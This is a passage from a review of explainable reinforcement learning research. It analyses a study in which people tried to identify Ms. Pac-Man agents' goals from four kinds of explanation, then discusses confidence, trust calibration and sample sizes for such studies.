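Higher ratings of trust are also an improvement only if the agent deserves that trust. In a 2022 version of their survey, Milani and colleagues warned that made-up but plausible reasons can increase trust without giving people any grounds for it. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) warned that ratings can mislead, and so can tests on proxy tasks, which are artificial substitutes for the work people would really do with the system.

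### Identifying the goals of four Ms. Pac-Man agents

In 2025, Towers and colleagues compared four kinds of explanation using a goal identification test and asked people how confident they were. They trained one Ms. Pac-Man agent to eat dots, one to eat energy pills and ghosts, one to survive, and one to lose a life quickly. They included the last goal to see whether people would recognise behaviour that makes no sense for a human player.

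The participants were 100 people recruited online in North America and the UK. Each person tried all four kinds of explanation in random order: replays of similar scenes from training, a summary of the rewards expected over the next 40 steps, a sentence describing the next action, and a SARFA saliency map. There were four questions for each kind. Each question showed a game screen with an explanation of one agent's decision there, and the participant chose between the four goals. Guessing would get 25% right on average.

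| Explanation | Correct answers | People with 3 or 4 of 4 correct | Correct when confident | Average rating for understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed training scenes | 53.0% | 44 | 57% | 3.56 |
| Expected future rewards | 34.9% | 9 | 37% | 3.01 |
| Next action | 28.7% | 8 | 28% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 5 | 24% | 3.23 |

The third column is easier to judge beside the results of guessing. A guesser has a 1 in 4 chance of getting each question right and a 3 in 4 chance of getting it wrong. There are four ways to get exactly three right, since any one of the four answers can be the wrong one, so the chance of getting three or four right is

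4 × (1/4)³ × (3/4) + (1/4)⁴ = 12/256 + 1/256 = 13/256 ≈ 5%

About 5 of 100 guessers would therefore reach this score. With replayed scenes, 44 people reached it, and with saliency maps 5 did, the number expected from guessing. If people had guessed all 400 answers for one kind of explanation, their overall accuracy would usually have been between 21% and 29%. Accuracy for both saliency maps and next actions falls in this range.

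Accuracy also depended on the agent's goal. When shown replayed scenes, people recognised the agent that hunted ghosts 69.3% of the time and the one that ate dots 40.5%. They mistook the dot-eating agent for the ghost hunter slightly more often than they identified it correctly. Towers and colleagues found that replays worked worst for goals with overlapping strategies.

The summary of expected rewards worked mainly for the agent that tried to lose a life, which people identified 50.5% of the time. It was the only agent with negative rewards, so people could identify it from the minus sign alone. For the other three goals, people would have needed to work out the goal from the size and timing of the rewards, and their accuracy was close to chance.

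When people saw the description of the next action, they recognised the agent that was trying to survive 46.5% of the time, but they also chose "survive" for many of the others. They gave this answer 144 times in 400, and it was right only about a third of the time. They may have chosen it because they found it natural for an agent to try to stay alive.

When people saw saliency maps, their most common answer was wrong for all four goals. For the agent that tried to lose a life, 37 answers were "eat dots", more than for any other goal. Towers and colleagues think people assumed the agent would pay attention to the same objects as a human with that goal.

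### Confident and wrong

After each question, participants rated how confident they were in their answer. They were confident or very confident about 859 of their 1,600 answers, and 533 of those were wrong. Confidence was the best indicator of correctness with replayed scenes, where very confident answers were right 60.3% of the time and unconfident ones 31.2%. With descriptions of the next action, very confident answers were right only 20.8% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

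People also rated how well they understood each kind of explanation overall. They rated the replays and the descriptions of the next action almost equally, although they did nearly twice as well with the replays. The summary of expected rewards got the lowest rating but produced the second-best results. A developer using these ratings to choose between the summary and the descriptions would have picked the descriptions, which gave people almost no information about the goal.

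The sentence "Ms. Pac-Man will go left" is easy to understand, so people may have rated how well they understood the sentence, even though the question asked about the agent's goal. People needed some idea of what a reward is to understand the summary of expected rewards, so they may have noticed their confusion more readily.

The participants' age, gender, education and prior knowledge of AI and Ms. Pac-Man together accounted for only 22% of the variation in their accuracy. The best participant got 9 of the 16 questions right.

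### How far the Ms. Pac-Man result reaches

Replayed scenes had an advantage in this test because they were the only explanation that showed the agent playing. Random clips of the same length might have helped just as much. The study had no group that saw such clips, so we can't tell whether choosing a similar training scene made any difference. The description of the next action is close to a no-explanation baseline, but it shows only how well people do without seeing the agent play.

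Mark Towers, the first author, had devised the two most successful methods, the replays and the summary of expected rewards. Both concern the agent's future, which suits a test about goals. Saliency maps and descriptions of the next action explain a single decision, so they might do better in another test. This doesn't make the comparison unfair if the aim is to know an agent's goal, but other researchers should repeat it with methods they did not invent.

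Four questions are also too few to judge an individual. About 68% of people guessing at random would get at least one right, and 67 people did so with saliency maps. Towers and colleagues would now consider showing each person fewer kinds of explanation, with ten or twelve questions for each. About one person in 2,500 would get 9 or more of 12 right by guessing, so a score that high would be convincing evidence that the person wasn't guessing.

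Participants had to answer comprehension questions at the start and before each new kind of explanation, but there were no later checks that they were still paying attention. Several people said the survey or the explanations had confused them. Some wrong answers may therefore reflect haste or unclear instructions.

The agents also sometimes made moves that would look poor to someone who knew their goal, so a careful participant could have reasoned correctly from a bad move and still inferred the wrong goal. Towers and colleagues suggest training the agents for longer, perhaps for 200 million steps instead of 10 million. That would make the test clearer, though users of real agents also have to deal with imperfect ones.

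### What a sound study needs

A study needs a control group that watches the agent play without explanations, for as long as the other groups do. Without this group, researchers can't tell whether people learned something from the explanations or would have worked it out anyway. Another group could get placebo explanations, to show whether people benefit from the content or just pay closer attention when there is something to read.

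The test should include situations in which the agent does something unexpected. If an agent makes the obvious move in 9 of 10 test scenes, a spectator who always predicts the obvious move scores 90%, so even a perfect explanation can add only 10 percentage points. If the agent makes the obvious move in half the scenes, an explanation can add up to 50 points. But the scenes shouldn't all be surprising, or people will learn to pick whatever they wouldn't have expected.

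Researchers who care about trust should measure whether it is warranted. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) calls this trust calibration, which means knowing when to trust a system and when not to. The review cites a 60-person study in which meaningless explanations made it harder for people to judge how well a system performed.

Researchers can measure calibration by letting people accept or block the agent's moves. Suppose 15 of 20 proposed moves are good. Someone who accepts everything is right 15 times. Someone who accepts 14 good moves and 1 bad one is right 18 times, because they also block 4 bad moves. The second person is the better supervisor but might well report less trust on a questionnaire.

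Finally, a study needs enough participants to detect the effect being tested. Researchers often express an effect as d, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. By a common rule of thumb, each group needs about 16/d² people for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The difference in how fast the Overcooked players improved had a d of 0.59, so a new study would need about 16/0.59² ≈ 46 people in each group to detect an effect of that size. Fernandes and Sardinha had only 14 people without announcements and 24 with them, which is why they call their study exploratory.

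Very small studies can produce striking results by chance. Zhang and colleagues tested causal graphs on eight strategy-game experts, who got all 8 predictions right with the graphs and 4 of 8 right without them. If the graphs made no difference and the four wrong answers fell at random among the 16 predictions, all four would still be in the same condition, either with or without the graphs, in 1 of 13 such studies.
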